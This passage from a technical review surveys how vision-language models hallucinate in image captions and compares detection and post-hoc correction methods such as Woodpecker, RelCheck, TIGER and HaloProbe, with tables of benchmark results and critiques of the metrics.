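| CIDEr, BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE | Similarity to captions by people | Lower if those captions mention Dhaka |
| CLIPScore | Similarity of image and caption embeddings | Unpredictable |
| InfoMetIC | Informativeness and fit with the image | Unpredictable |
| Recognition accuracy | Presence of the subject's name | None |
| CHAIR | Objects absent from the image | None |
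| Precision of names | Names in the published caption | Lower if that caption does not mention Delhi |

None of these measures involves checking the fort's location. Li and colleagues came closer to such a check when they also had GPT-4V rate 500 captions for errors in objects, colours, locations and relations. AKGMA scored 9.26 out of 10 with the knowledge graph and 8.12 without it, but GPT-4V can make recognition errors too.

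### Supplying facts or correcting afterwards

No published experiment appears to try both approaches on the same captions. The nearest is *KR-VLM*, a preprint on question answering by Lim and Ross. It reports a "factual consistency score" of 76.1% for a model that retrieves facts before answering, 72.8% for one that checks its answers afterwards, and 68.3% for one with no added facts. The comparison deserves little weight because Lim and Ross introduce the score themselves and do not describe how the model checked its answers. Their own model was also trained on a similar consistency score, which gives it an advantage. It may also have avoided some errors by leaving things out, since missing information accounted for 55% of its wrong answers, compared with 12% for the original model.

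The two approaches therefore have to be compared mainly by how they work. Supplying facts can turn "a tower" into "the Space Needle", but a corrector that starts from the names in a caption cannot. However, the captioner may fail to use the facts or may combine them wrongly, and only a check of the finished text would catch that. Neither approach deals with a caption that mentions a dog that isn't in the image, unless it also uses information from the image, such as AKGMA's scene graph.

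Both fail in a similar way when the first guess at the entity is wrong. If a program links a photo of Lalbagh Fort to the Red Fort, it will give the location as Delhi, India, and the captioner will probably use it. Such mistakes can be hard to spot because the wrong entity may be plausible. Zhou and colleagues found this with their system for linking photos to Wikidata, which failed mainly on similar candidates, such as different medieval ruins.

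*Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different team from AKGMA's) measured how much wrong context can harm a captioner. It tested SmallCap, which receives captions of similar images before it writes. When the captions came from random images, SmallCap's CIDEr score fell to as little as half its score with no added captions. Given two irrelevant captions and one relevant one, it copied words shared by the irrelevant pair 20.8% of the time. SmallCap is a small, older model and the added text was captions, not graph facts, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Training on a more varied selection of retrieved captions made SmallCap less likely to copy them.

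Post-hoc correction at least lets the VLM write its first caption without seeing wrong facts from the graph, and a bad edit can be undone if that caption is kept.

Correction is also easier to add to an existing system. It needs only the finished text, so it works with any captioner, including closed commercial models. AKGMA needs access to every layer of its language model and trains on two million Wikipedia images. It also runs a detector, a scene-graph program and a second language model for each photo. Putting a few triples into an ordinary prompt would take much less computation than AKGMA, and K-Replay adds no computation after training.

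A corrector can also record the reason for each change. For example, it can log that it replaced "Delhi" with "Dhaka" because of the triple (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka), and a reader can check that triple. AKGMA could list the triples it selected, but they reach the main language model as vectors already mixed with information from the image, so a reader can't tell from the list which triple, if any, led to a particular word.

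## Labelled captions: which errors occur in everyday scenes and what counts as one

A knowledge graph can help only with errors about things it covers, whether a program consults it before or after the VLM writes a caption. Few errors in captions of everyday photos are about such things. The most detailed count comes from VisionHall, the dataset that Wada and colleagues built for *ZINA*. Twelve models, from older captioners such as GIT to GPT-4o, wrote its 6,854 descriptions of 4,759 images. Then 211 crowdworkers marked the wrong words and sorted them into the six types of error described earlier.

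### The most common errors

The table gives each type's share of all the errors the workers marked.

| Type of error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | All twelve models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 30.1% | 27.3% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| Attribute | 34.7% | 33.8% | 36.7% | 31.1% |
| Number | 10.0% | 9.8% | 6.2% | 10.5% |
| Misread writing | 12.3% | 15.0% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Relation | 8.2% | 11.4% | 7.3% | 9.1% |
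| Named entity | 4.6% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 4.6% |

Object and attribute errors together make up 61% to 77% of the total for the three models with separate results, while named-entity errors make up only 0.8% to 4.6%. A model that writes few names can have a low share of named-entity errors even if it often gets those names wrong. Wada and colleagues don't report how many errors each column is based on, so the 0.8% could be a handful of cases.

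The workers saw an image and a caption and clicked on each wrong word, ignoring grammar mistakes. The researchers discarded suspicious-looking responses but do not report how often two workers agreed.

Named-entity errors are probably undercounted, since an annotator has to know a place to notice that its name is wrong. The photos come from *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (Urbanek, Bordes and colleagues, 2023), for which crowdworkers wrote very long descriptions of 7,805 images. One worker described an ornate building with arches, statues and the words "Dem Wahren, Schonen" along the top. The inscription matches that of the Alte Oper, Frankfurt's old opera house, but the worker did not name the building. If a VLM had called it the Vienna State Opera, an annotator could easily have accepted that name.

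### How many errors a name lookup could reach

Named-entity errors make up less than 5% of the errors in VisionHall, so a corrector limited to them could repair at most that share. A corrector that looks entities up by name would repair even fewer, because the lookup cannot fix a wrong name.

The recognition tests indicate roughly how often the name is right. In the study by Min and colleagues, the model had recognised the subject in about 24% of its wrong answers. The study by Vo and colleagues used an easier recognition test and found 69% to 86%. If the same proportions held for the named-entity errors in VisionHall, a lookup would start from the right entry for 1% to 4% of all errors. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because both studies tested question answering rather than captioning.

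A list of local businesses might also help with misread writing, for example by matching a garbled shop sign to a real shop. That could bring the total that can be corrected to about 8% at most.

### Why travel and news photos may differ

Urbanek and colleagues drew their images at random from a "privacy-mitigated" part of SA-1B, a large collection of photos. Their published examples include dirty shoes on grass, an antique car and two women baking bread. Captions of such pictures rarely need names, unlike captions of travel photos, which often show a landmark, or news photos, which usually show a particular person at a particular event.

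*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that the VLM Pixtral-12B failed to identify the right entity in about 24% of images that each centred on one named entity. Some of these failures were only imprecise, such as "Jackson County" for City Point, Wisconsin. Others were near misses, such as "RMS Mauretania" for the ship SS Monterey. The 24% is a share of images, while VisionHall's 4.6% is a share of errors, so the two can't be compared directly. The result does suggest that named-entity errors would make up a much larger share of all errors in a collection of this kind, but a name-based corrector would miss errors like the one about the ship.

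### Error rates in newer models

VisionHall's models date from 2025 or earlier, and captions have improved since. For *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked about 93,000 sentences from captions by ten models. They found errors in 26.6% of the sentences by ShareGPT, a captioner from 2023, compared with 7.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6.5% for GPT-5. A GPT-5 caption had 4.5 labelled sentences on average, so if errors occurred independently across sentences, about 26% of its captions would contain at least one error.

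Attribute errors were the most common type for many of the models. The categories don't include named entities, so the study's results can't be used to update VisionHall's figure for them.

Annotators could label a sentence "unknown" if an object was too small to make out or the claim concerned something invisible, such as a smell, and the researchers excluded those sentences. They combined several annotators' votes, giving more weight to the most reliable people, and settled doubtful cases themselves. When they rechecked 539 sentences, they judged 97% of the labels correct. That is a good result, but a 3% rate of wrong labels is fairly large compared with a 6.5% rate of wrong sentences. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as a hallucination.

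VLMs then scored how well each sentence fitted its image. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a correct sentence scores higher than an incorrect one, given here as a percentage, so guessing gives 50. Gemini 3 Pro did best, averaging 79.8 over eight captioners, but it scored only 54.2 on its own captions. GPT-5 averaged 77.9 and scored 69.8 on its own. A corrector that checks captions against the image should therefore use a different model from the one that wrote them, although GPT-5 scored only 60.4 on Gemini's captions.

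### Mentions that are not claims

All these counts depend on deciding what a caption claims. "A bench for people to sit on" mentions people only to explain what the bench is for, so the caption is true of an empty bench. A program that extracts "people" and finds none in the image would wrongly report a hallucination.

Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, call such mentions non-assertive and divide them into four kinds:

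- Purpose: "a bench for people to sit on"
- Depiction: "a painting of a ship"
- Negation: "no cars are visible"
- Hedging: "possibly a remote control"

The NAME-Bench dataset, published in October 2026, has 25,497 mentions of objects in captions that five VLMs wrote for COCO images. Each mention has two labels, one for whether the caption asserts that the object is there and one for whether the image contains it. A mention counts as a hallucination only if the caption asserts an object that is absent from the image. The table shows how often each model produced hallucinations and non-assertive mentions on randomly chosen images.

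| Model | Asserted objects that were absent | Non-assertive share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.2% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 5.7% | 4.4% |

The four newer models hallucinate far less than LLaVA-1.5 but use more non-assertive language, which distorts CHAIR, the usual measure of invented objects. In 1,000 mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 are non-assertive, and CHAIR counts 49% of them, about 25, as hallucinations. Of the other 950, about 63 are real hallucinations, and CHAIR counts 68% of these, about 43. It misses the rest because it also accepts objects that people named in their own captions. So about 25 of the 68 hallucinations that CHAIR counts, or 37%, are actually non-assertive mentions. This share is 28% to 37% for the four newer models and about 2% for LLaVA-1.5.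 A corrector could therefore improve its CHAIR score by deleting true statements such as "no cars are visible".

GPT-4o decided from the text alone whether each mention was an assertion, and COCO's existing annotations, which miss some objects, determined whether the object was present. Two people independently relabelled 250 mentions and agreed on 91.8% of them. Since 200 of the 250 came from the non-assertive groups, two people could agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

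$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Hsu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79, which implies chance agreement of about 61%. GPT-4o's label matched the human one for 90.9% of mentions on average. Hedges caused the most disagreement, and it is debatable whether "possibly a bird" weakly claims that there is a bird. Treating hedges as claims did not remove the disagreement over other kinds of mention.

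### False alarms and the cost of removing them

Hsu and colleagues also tested twelve hallucination detectors, most of which use signals from inside the VLM, such as how strongly each word depends on the image. They set every detector to flag 10% of the objects that were both asserted and present. At that setting, they flagged 14% to 80% of non-assertive mentions, depending on the detector and the captioner. Detectors trained on labelled examples averaged 56%, and those without training averaged 31%.

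One remedy is to train a detector on non-assertive mentions labelled as harmless. The table shows how this affects Lookback Lens, a detector that compares the VLM's attention to its input with its attention to the text it has already written. "After" means after training with all the available non-assertive examples. Recall is the share of real hallucinations that the detector flags.

| Captioner | False alarms before | False alarms after | Recall before | Recall after |
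|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40% | 1% | 54% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66% | 5% | 64% | 52% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 9% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67% | 7% | 64% | 51% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 80% | 7% | 71% | 61% |

On LLaVA-1.5, about 100 non-assertive examples were enough to cut false alarms to 4%. The newer models needed five to ten times as many for a comparable correction, and recall fell by 8 to 13 points. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these models word real hallucinations and non-assertive mentions of absent objects in similar ways, which makes the two hard to separate.

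The same problem affects any corrector that checks every noun it extracts. Such a program would remove the people from the bench caption and might delete the horse from "a poster of a horse". Extracting whole claims is safer if the program has a rule for which relations imply presence. It can then extract the triple (poster, depicts, horse) without concluding that a horse is present.

Proper names need the same care, although NAME-Bench covers only COCO's 80 kinds of object. Given the hypothetical caption "A stall in Dhaka selling models of the Eiffel Tower", a landmark corrector that extracts "Dhaka" and "Eiffel Tower" would find that the tower is in Paris and might change "Dhaka" to "Paris".

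Hsu and colleagues consider it too resource-intensive to call a language model for each mention while a VLM is still generating the caption. Post-hoc correction starts from a finished caption, so a single call could sort all the mentions into claims and non-claims before any lookup.

### Finding the wrong words in a long caption

To repair a caption without changing the rest, a corrector has to identify which words are wrong. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested this on 1,000 images, 200 from each of five domains. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions, which average about 200 words. The last column of the table shows the number of marked errors divided by the total length of the captions.

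| Domain | Captions with an error | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Nature photos | 26% | 2.3 |
| Charts | 41% | 4.9 |
| Screenshots of software | 68% | 7.0 |
| Film stills | 88% | 14.3 |
| Film posters | 90% | 11.2 |

The nature photos are the closest to everyday scenes, and their errors mostly concern colours and kinds of object. Errors about spatial relations are the most common in film stills and posters, while misread text is the most common error in screenshots and charts.

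Annotators from a professional company corrected each caption while keeping as much of its wording as possible, and a program compared the two versions to find the changed words. The company's staff checked one another's work, and the researchers sent back any batch that fell below 97% in a final inspection. The researchers don't report how often annotators agreed. They paid 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 for one without to encourage thorough checking, but the higher rate might also have encouraged annotators to mark doubtful cases as errors.

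The task for a VLM was to copy the caption and put tags around the wrong tokens. If $H$ is the set of tokens that are wrong and $\hat{H}$ the set that the model tagged, the scores are

$$P = \frac{|\hat{H} \cap H|}{|\hat{H}|} \qquad R = \frac{|\hat{H} \cap H|}{|H|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a caption has four wrong tokens and a model tags five tokens, two of them correctly, the model's precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.5 and its $F_1$ is about 0.44. The best model in the test, Qwen3.5-397B, had an $F_1$ of 0.13. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.07. Stronger models have appeared since.

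The scoring may make these results look worse than they are. Qwen's $F_1$ is lower than both its precision (0.15) and its recall (0.16), so the scores must be averages over captions. About 37% of the captions have no errors, and the paper does not explain how those are scored. If they count as zero, even a perfect model would get only 0.63.

The same models did much better on errors the researchers had inserted. Gemini 3 Flash changed details in the corrected captions, and GPT-5.2, which could not see the images, tried to spot the changes. The researchers removed the ones it found and repeated the process, so that finding the remaining errors would require looking at the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 on this version, more than five times its score on real errors. The models ranked similarly on both, so inserted errors are useful for comparing models, but scores on them greatly overstate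 how well a corrector would find a VLM's own mistakes.

*ZINA* is also the name of Wada and colleagues' system for finding errors. One VLM lists suspected wrong words, an ordinary program tags them in the caption, and another VLM reviews each tag. Its $F_1$ on VisionHall was 0.45, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4o, under scoring that also accounts for the type of error. Both systems received a detailed human-written description of the photo. GPT-4o scored 0.27 with this description but without the photo, so nearly all of its success came from comparing two texts. A corrector would not have such a description for a new photo.

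## Correction experiments on everyday scenes

Stored facts about the world can't show whether a particular photo contains a bench, so a corrector for everyday scenes has to get its evidence from the photo itself. In *Woodpecker*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023) adapted an idea from text-only fact-checking. Programs that correct text usually retrieve relevant knowledge from a database or the web, but Yin and colleagues considered this inappropriate for an image and its caption. Their system instead builds a "visual knowledge base" for each photo, which contains only claims about that photo.

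RelCheck and TIGER, two systems from 2026, store some or all of this evidence as a scene graph. In the paper that introduced TIGER, *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) broke a sample of COCO captions into 637 claims and judged that graph triples could express 87% of them. Most of the others were abstract, subjective or causal.

### Woodpecker's five steps

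Woodpecker corrects a caption without retraining the model that wrote it. Given the caption "The man is wearing a black hat", it works as follows:

1. A language model, originally GPT-3.5-turbo, extracts the main objects, "man" and "hat".
2. The language model writes questions about them, such as how many hats there are and what colour the hat is.
3. Two other models answer from the photo. Grounding DINO, a detector that can search for any noun phrase, finds and counts the objects. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, deals with colours, positions and actions.
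4. The program turns the answers into statements, such as "There is no hat" or "The hat is brown".
5. The language model rewrites the caption to agree with the statements. It also adds the coordinates of a box around each object, so that a reader can check the correction.

The prompt for step 1 asks only for objects that the caption says are certainly there, and the prompt for step 2 rules out questions about anything qualified by "maybe" or "likely". This should prevent some false alarms about objects the caption mentions only tentatively. However, a detection error carries over into the corrected caption. If Grounding DINO misses a small cup, the statement becomes "There is no cup" and the rewrite removes the cup from the caption even though it is in the image.

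Yin and colleagues reported large improvements, but they tested models from 2023 that made many more mistakes than current ones. Later tests of the method are a better guide to how well it works.

### POPE and MME

Several of these experiments use POPE and MME, two collections of yes-or-no questions about photos. POPE's questions are only about whether an object is present, as in "Is there a dog in the image?", and the right answer is "yes" half the time. Its three versions differ in which absent objects they include. The random version uses objects drawn at random, the popular version uses the most common objects in the collection, and the adversarial version uses objects that often appear alongside those in the photo. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes".

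MME covers more abilities, but hallucination researchers mostly use four of its parts: existence, count, position and colour. Each part has 30 photos with two questions per photo, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score for a part is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times (\text{accuracy} + \text{accuracy}^+)$$

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and accuracy<sup>+</sup> is the share of photos for which both answers are correct. The maximum is 200 per part and 800 in total. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50 on each part, because it gets half the questions right but never both questions about the same photo.

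In the original tests, Woodpecker raised the score of LLaVA, an open VLM, from 78 to 155 on colour but only from 53 to 55 on position. Yin and colleagues suggested that BLIP-2 was weak at judging positions and that the language model had trouble working them out from box coordinates.

### RelCheck's three layers of evidence

Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos (2026), in *RelCheck*, a paper from September, address this weakness by giving the corrector more evidence about relations. Their system has three layers:

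- The claim layer contains Woodpecker-style statements about objects and attributes.
- The scene-graph layer contains triples such as (cat, wearing, hat). A model called RelTR produces them from the photo, and RelCheck keeps those with a confidence of at least 0.30.
- The geometry layer compares the boxes that Grounding DINO draws around the objects.

The geometry layer needs no trained model beyond the detector. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the horizontal centres of two boxes, as fractions of the image's width, then

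$$A \text{ is left of } B \iff x_A < x_B - 0.08$$

The program records a fire hydrant centred at 0.30 as left of a car centred at 0.70, but if the centres were at 0.50 and 0.55, it would record neither as left of the other. A similar rule covers "above". An object counts as "on or inside" another if its box lies within the other's box, with a 5% tolerance. In one test, LLaVA put a car on the left of a fire hydrant. The boxes showed the car on the right, so the corrector changed the answer.

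The layers can disagree, so the corrector's prompt ranks them by reliability and includes rules for conflicts. If the scene graph contradicts the caption but the claim layer supports it, the corrector should follow the claim layer. The corrector must not reject "on", "under" or "behind" based on geometry alone, because flat boxes don't show depth.

RelCheck also limits the size of each correction, measured by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the old text into the new one. If the distance is below 3 or above 50, the program returns the original text. The lower limit is meant to reject trivial changes, and the upper limit to prevent wholesale rewriting, which could add new hallucinations.

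Both limits can also block good corrections. Changing "hat" to "cap" takes only two replacements, so RelCheck would reject it. Removing "with several people standing around in the background" takes more than 50 deletions, so the phrase would stay even if those people weren't in the photo. The limits suit the short answers in Patil and colleagues' tests better than long captions, in which several repairs could easily add up to more than 50 characters.

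### What RelCheck's extra evidence achieved

Patil and colleagues corrected answers from the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, a 2023 model. They compared RelCheck with their own version of Woodpecker, which replaces the original's GPT-3.5-turbo and BLIP-2 with GPT-5.4-mini.

| Part of MME | Uncorrected | Woodpecker | RelCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 130.0 | 185.0 | 195.0 |
| Count | 58.3 | 146.7 | 146.7 |
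| Position | 50.0 | 103.3 | 135.0 |
| Colour | 55.0 | 150.0 | 153.3 |
| Total | 293.3 | 585.0 | 630.0 |

Uncorrected LLaVA scored 50.0 on position, which is what a model would score by always answering "yes", so there was much to correct. Most of RelCheck's 45-point advantage over Woodpecker also comes from the position questions, where the geometry layer had evidence for 52 of the 60.

The gap between RelCheck and Woodpecker is smaller when counted in questions. They differed on 35 of the 240 questions, with RelCheck right on 21 and Woodpecker on 14. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. On position, RelCheck got a net five more questions right and had both answers right for seven more photos, which is why the score rose by 31.7 points.

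RelCheck also uses a stronger corrector, GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting, while the Woodpecker version uses GPT-5.4-mini. To test the corrector's effect separately, Patil and colleagues gave the stronger corrector only the claim layer. It scored 580, slightly below Woodpecker's 585, so the stronger corrector alone does not explain the gain. Adding geometry raised the total to 618.3, and adding the scene graph raised it to 630.0. The difference between 580 and 630 was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

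However, they did not test the weaker corrector with all three layers, so it may take a strong model to interpret the extra evidence. The cause of part of the gain is also unclear. Of the 38.3 points gained when geometry was added, only 16.7 were in position. The other 21.6 were in existence and colour, where geometry provided evidence for just five questions. Ordinary variation in the corrector's answers is a likelier explanation for those 21.6 points, though five questions could in theory account for them.

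On the adversarial version of POPE, correction raised LLaVA's precision from 0.57 to 0.83 and its overall accuracy from 62% to 81%, but lowered its recall from 0.98 to 0.80. Uncorrected LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question, so it rarely missed an object that was there. The corrected system answered "no" for about one in five real objects, largely because it relied on a detector that had failed to find them. In a caption, the same mistakes would remove true details. The Woodpecker version had almost the same recall.

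### How TIGER scores a claim

TIGER checks whole captions rather than yes-or-no answers, using the same VLM that wrote them. The VLM first builds a graph of triples from the photo alone, then another from the caption alone. A program compares the two graphs and selects the riskiest fifth of the caption's claims. The VLM then checks each selected claim against the photo again and corrects, keeps or removes it. TIGER repeats the process up to five times, rebuilding the caption's graph each time but reusing the photo's graph.

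The program uses the embedding model from Hossain's landmark prototype to compare a claim $f$ with a photo triple $g$. Let $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_o$ be the similarities of their subjects, relations and objects, with negative values set to zero. The support and conflict scores are

$$s(f) = \max_g \frac{\sigma_s + \sigma_r + \sigma_o}{3} \qquad c(f) = \max_g \frac{\sigma_s + \sigma_r}{2}\,(1-\sigma_o)$$

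Support is high when some photo triple closely matches the claim. Conflict is high when a photo triple has a similar subject and relation but a different object. The risk combines them:

$$r(f) = (1 - s(f)) + \lambda\, c(f)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the COCO experiments. Suppose a caption mentions a red bicycle, but the only triple from the photo is (bicycle, is, blue). The subjects and relations match exactly, so $\sigma_s = \sigma_r = 1$. If the similarity of "red" and "blue" is 0.6, then

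$$s = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.6}{3} \approx 0.87 \qquad c = 1 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.4 \qquad r \approx 0.13 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.33$$

The correct claim, (bicycle, is, blue), would have a risk of 0.

The formula is less suited to wrong relations and invented objects. If the caption has a cat on the table and the photo's graph has it under the table, both triples have the table as their object, so the conflict between them is zero. For invented objects, the difficulty is that TIGER's extraction prompt represents the presence of a bench as (bench, exists in, image). If the photo's graph contains (woman, exists in, image), two of the three parts match, so the bench's support is at least 0.67 and lack of support adds at most 0.33 to its risk. Other triples in the graph may add some conflict, but the risk of an invented bench won't necessarily stand out.

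In the full version of TIGER, a claim also gets support from other claims in the caption about the same thing, multiplied by 0.7 for each step between them. This protects true details that are missing from the photo's graph, but it also protects invented details about real objects, such as a hat on a man who is in the photo but isn't wearing one.

### TIGER and Woodpecker on COCO captions

The main experiment used 1,000 COCO photos and three runs of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model with seven billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also tested three proprietary models. In the table, "self-feedback" means that the model was given its caption and the photo, wrote a critique, then revised the caption. The percentages are CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, the share of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the photo.

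| Model | Uncorrected | Self-feedback | Woodpecker | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

TIGER had the lowest rate for all four models. GPT-5.5's uncorrected rate may be high partly because it mentions more objects, including some that COCO's annotators missed. CHAIR also counts many objects as errors when a caption mentions them without claiming they are in the photo. The high rate therefore does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.5 describes photos less accurately than a small open model.

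Woodpecker made Qwen's captions worse but improved those of the proprietary models. One likely reason is that each VLM also served as the language model in its own Woodpecker pipeline, so a small model had to write the questions and the final correction for Qwen's captions. Unlike the original method, the re-test checked the photo only with Grounding DINO, without a question-answering model like BLIP-2. If the detector didn't find an object, such as a bench, the program skipped it, whereas the original would have stated "There is no bench". The corrector therefore had to infer that the object was absent from the lack of any statement about it, which a small model may do less reliably.

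For Qwen, TIGER reduced the number of captions with errors from 70 to 50 in 1,000. The reported variation between runs is about seven or eight captions, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Self-feedback added only ten captions with errors for Qwen, which is weak evidence of harm despite the paper's title. It clearly hurt Claude Haiku's captions but helped Gemini's.

### Does the caption bias the feedback?

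According to Zhao and colleagues, self-feedback failed because the caption influenced the check. If the caption mentions a boat, the model may interpret the photo as having one. They also found that models invented fewer objects when asked for a list of separate facts than when asked for a description. For one photo of a wakeboarder, Qwen described the tow rope as attached to a boat that was not visible, but did not mention a boat in its list of facts.

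One experiment tested this explanation on 1,000 photos that lacked an object commonly found in such scenes, such as a kitchen without a knife. It measured how often the feedback mentioned the missing object. The rate was 5% for self-feedback, 4% when the model received the two separate graphs as text, and 2% for TIGER. But these rates include correct criticisms, such as pointing out that there is no knife. TIGER's feedback also covers only a selection of claims, so any given word is less likely to appear in it. The results are consistent with biased feedback but don't establish it.

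Another comparison suggests that separating the graphs is not enough. When Qwen received both graphs as text without the risk scores, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> was about the same as with no correction. It fell to 5.0% only when the program also ranked the claims.

### Damaged graphs and computing time

The photo's graph can be wrong too, because a VLM produces it. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by deleting 30% of its facts, which raised TIGER's CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 5.0% to 5.4%. Adding the same proportion of facts from other photos raised it to 5.3%. The system evidently tolerates moderate damage to the graph, at least partly because the VLM receives the photo again during each repair, so the test doesn't establish how much the graph contributes. Deleting nearly all of the graph's facts would have been more informative.

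TIGER took 199 seconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with 38.5 seconds for captioning without correction and 246 seconds for Woodpecker. Limiting TIGER to three rounds gave a CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of 5.5% and reduced its time to 133 seconds, still more than three times as long as captioning without correction. These times depend on the hardware and software.

### Finding errors and fixing them

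A correction can fail because the system missed the error or because it found the error but repaired it badly. Basak, De and Desarkar (2026) separate these causes in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, a study of captions for drone photos. They used 4,884 captioned images for training and 1,232 for testing, from a dataset in which people had marked the wrong words.

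GPT-5.2 corrected the test captions without seeing the photos. In one condition it received the words that people had marked as wrong, and in another it received the words that a trained detector had flagged. Everything else stayed the same.

| Wrong words given to GPT-5.2 | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| None (original captions) | 47.9% | 7.0% |
| Predicted by the detector | 19.1% | 2.7% |
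| Marked by people | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Correction reduced CHAIR<sub>s</sub> by 88% with the human labels and by 60% with predicted labels. With predicted labels, 19.1% of captions still mentioned an absent object, and about 13 of those percentage points can be attributed to imperfect detection. Better detection would therefore help more than a better corrector, at least by this measure. However, CHAIR makes the repair look easy because deleting a wrong object counts as a complete success, even if the caption never names the right one.

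The detector, a version of the VLM InternVL3 with eight billion parameters, had an F<sub>1</sub> of 79% for finding the marked words. This is far above the scores on DetailVerifyBench, but the detector was trained on thousands of captions from the same collection as the test captions. About half the test captions had no errors, so answering "none" every time would have scored 43%. On captions with errors, the detector's F<sub>1</sub> was 72%.

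Showing GPT-5.2 the photo did not reduce the number of invented objects further. When humans marked the words, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> was 11.7% with the photo and 5.8% without it. GPT-5.2 may have introduced new errors while looking for replacements. The prompt used with the photos also described the marked words as suspicions to verify, so the model may have wrongly kept some of them.

Correctors made more informative repairs when they had the photo. When a caption had mistaken an auto-rickshaw for a car, correctors given the photo wrote "auto-rickshaw", while text-only ones deleted "car". Another caption mentioned a truck where the photo showed a car. Some text-only correctors wrote "vehicle", and others left the broken phrase "a parked next to a tree".

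Two students compared 100 original captions with versions corrected by a small Gemma model that could see the photos. They judged 80% of the corrected captions less hallucinated and 1% more hallucinated, and 73% more useful and 4% less useful. The sample probably contained more faulty captions than the collection as a whole, although Basak and colleagues describe it as random. A random sample would have contained about 49 captions without errors, and the detector leaves about 91% of such captions unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with an improvement in 80% of the sample.

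This approach is also much faster than TIGER. The detector took 0.30 seconds per image, and one of the better correctors, a larger Gemma model, took 0.27 seconds when it wasn't given the photo.

### Deleting without replacing

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani et al., 2026) limits the corrector to deletion. A detector marks each object in the caption that it classifies as hallucinated. GPT-5 then removes only the marked objects and adjusts the grammar slightly where necessary. Its prompt forbids replacing them with other objects, which might also be invented.

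The experiments tested the method on 500 COCO photos. The table gives results for captions the VLM generated by always choosing the most probable next token. F1 combines the share of mentioned objects that are present in the photo with the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions.

| Model | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> before | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
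| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% | 17.6% | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% | 12.2% | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% | 16.6% | 74.5 | 75.7 |

F1 can stay steady even when captions lose some detail, because mentioning fewer false objects can offset mentioning fewer true ones. The published figures imply that LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned about 67% of the annotated objects before correction and about 62% after. The loss was smaller for Qwen3-VL and close to zero for InternVL3.5.

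These rates are not comparable with those from the TIGER experiments. Uncorrected LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of 51.6% here but 6.0% in the TIGER results, even though both groups asked for detailed descriptions of COCO photos. The different caption limits, 512 tokens for HaloProbe and 128 for TIGER, seem unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

HaloProbe's detector needs access to the VLM's attention and token scores, so it doesn't work with closed commercial models. It also uses where and how often the caption mentions each object, since invented objects tend to appear late and only once. Without these clues, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR<sub>s</sub> after correction was 37.4% instead of 17.6%. Much of the detector's success therefore comes from regularities in how captions are written, so it could mistake a real object for an invented one when the object appears once near the end.

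Zohrabi and colleagues trained the detector on labels generated by CHAIR and also used CHAIR to evaluate it. The detector may have learned to repeat CHAIR's mistakes, such as counting an object as hallucinated when the caption mentions it without saying it is present. Training and testing on different photos does not remove this problem.

### Training a model to locate objects

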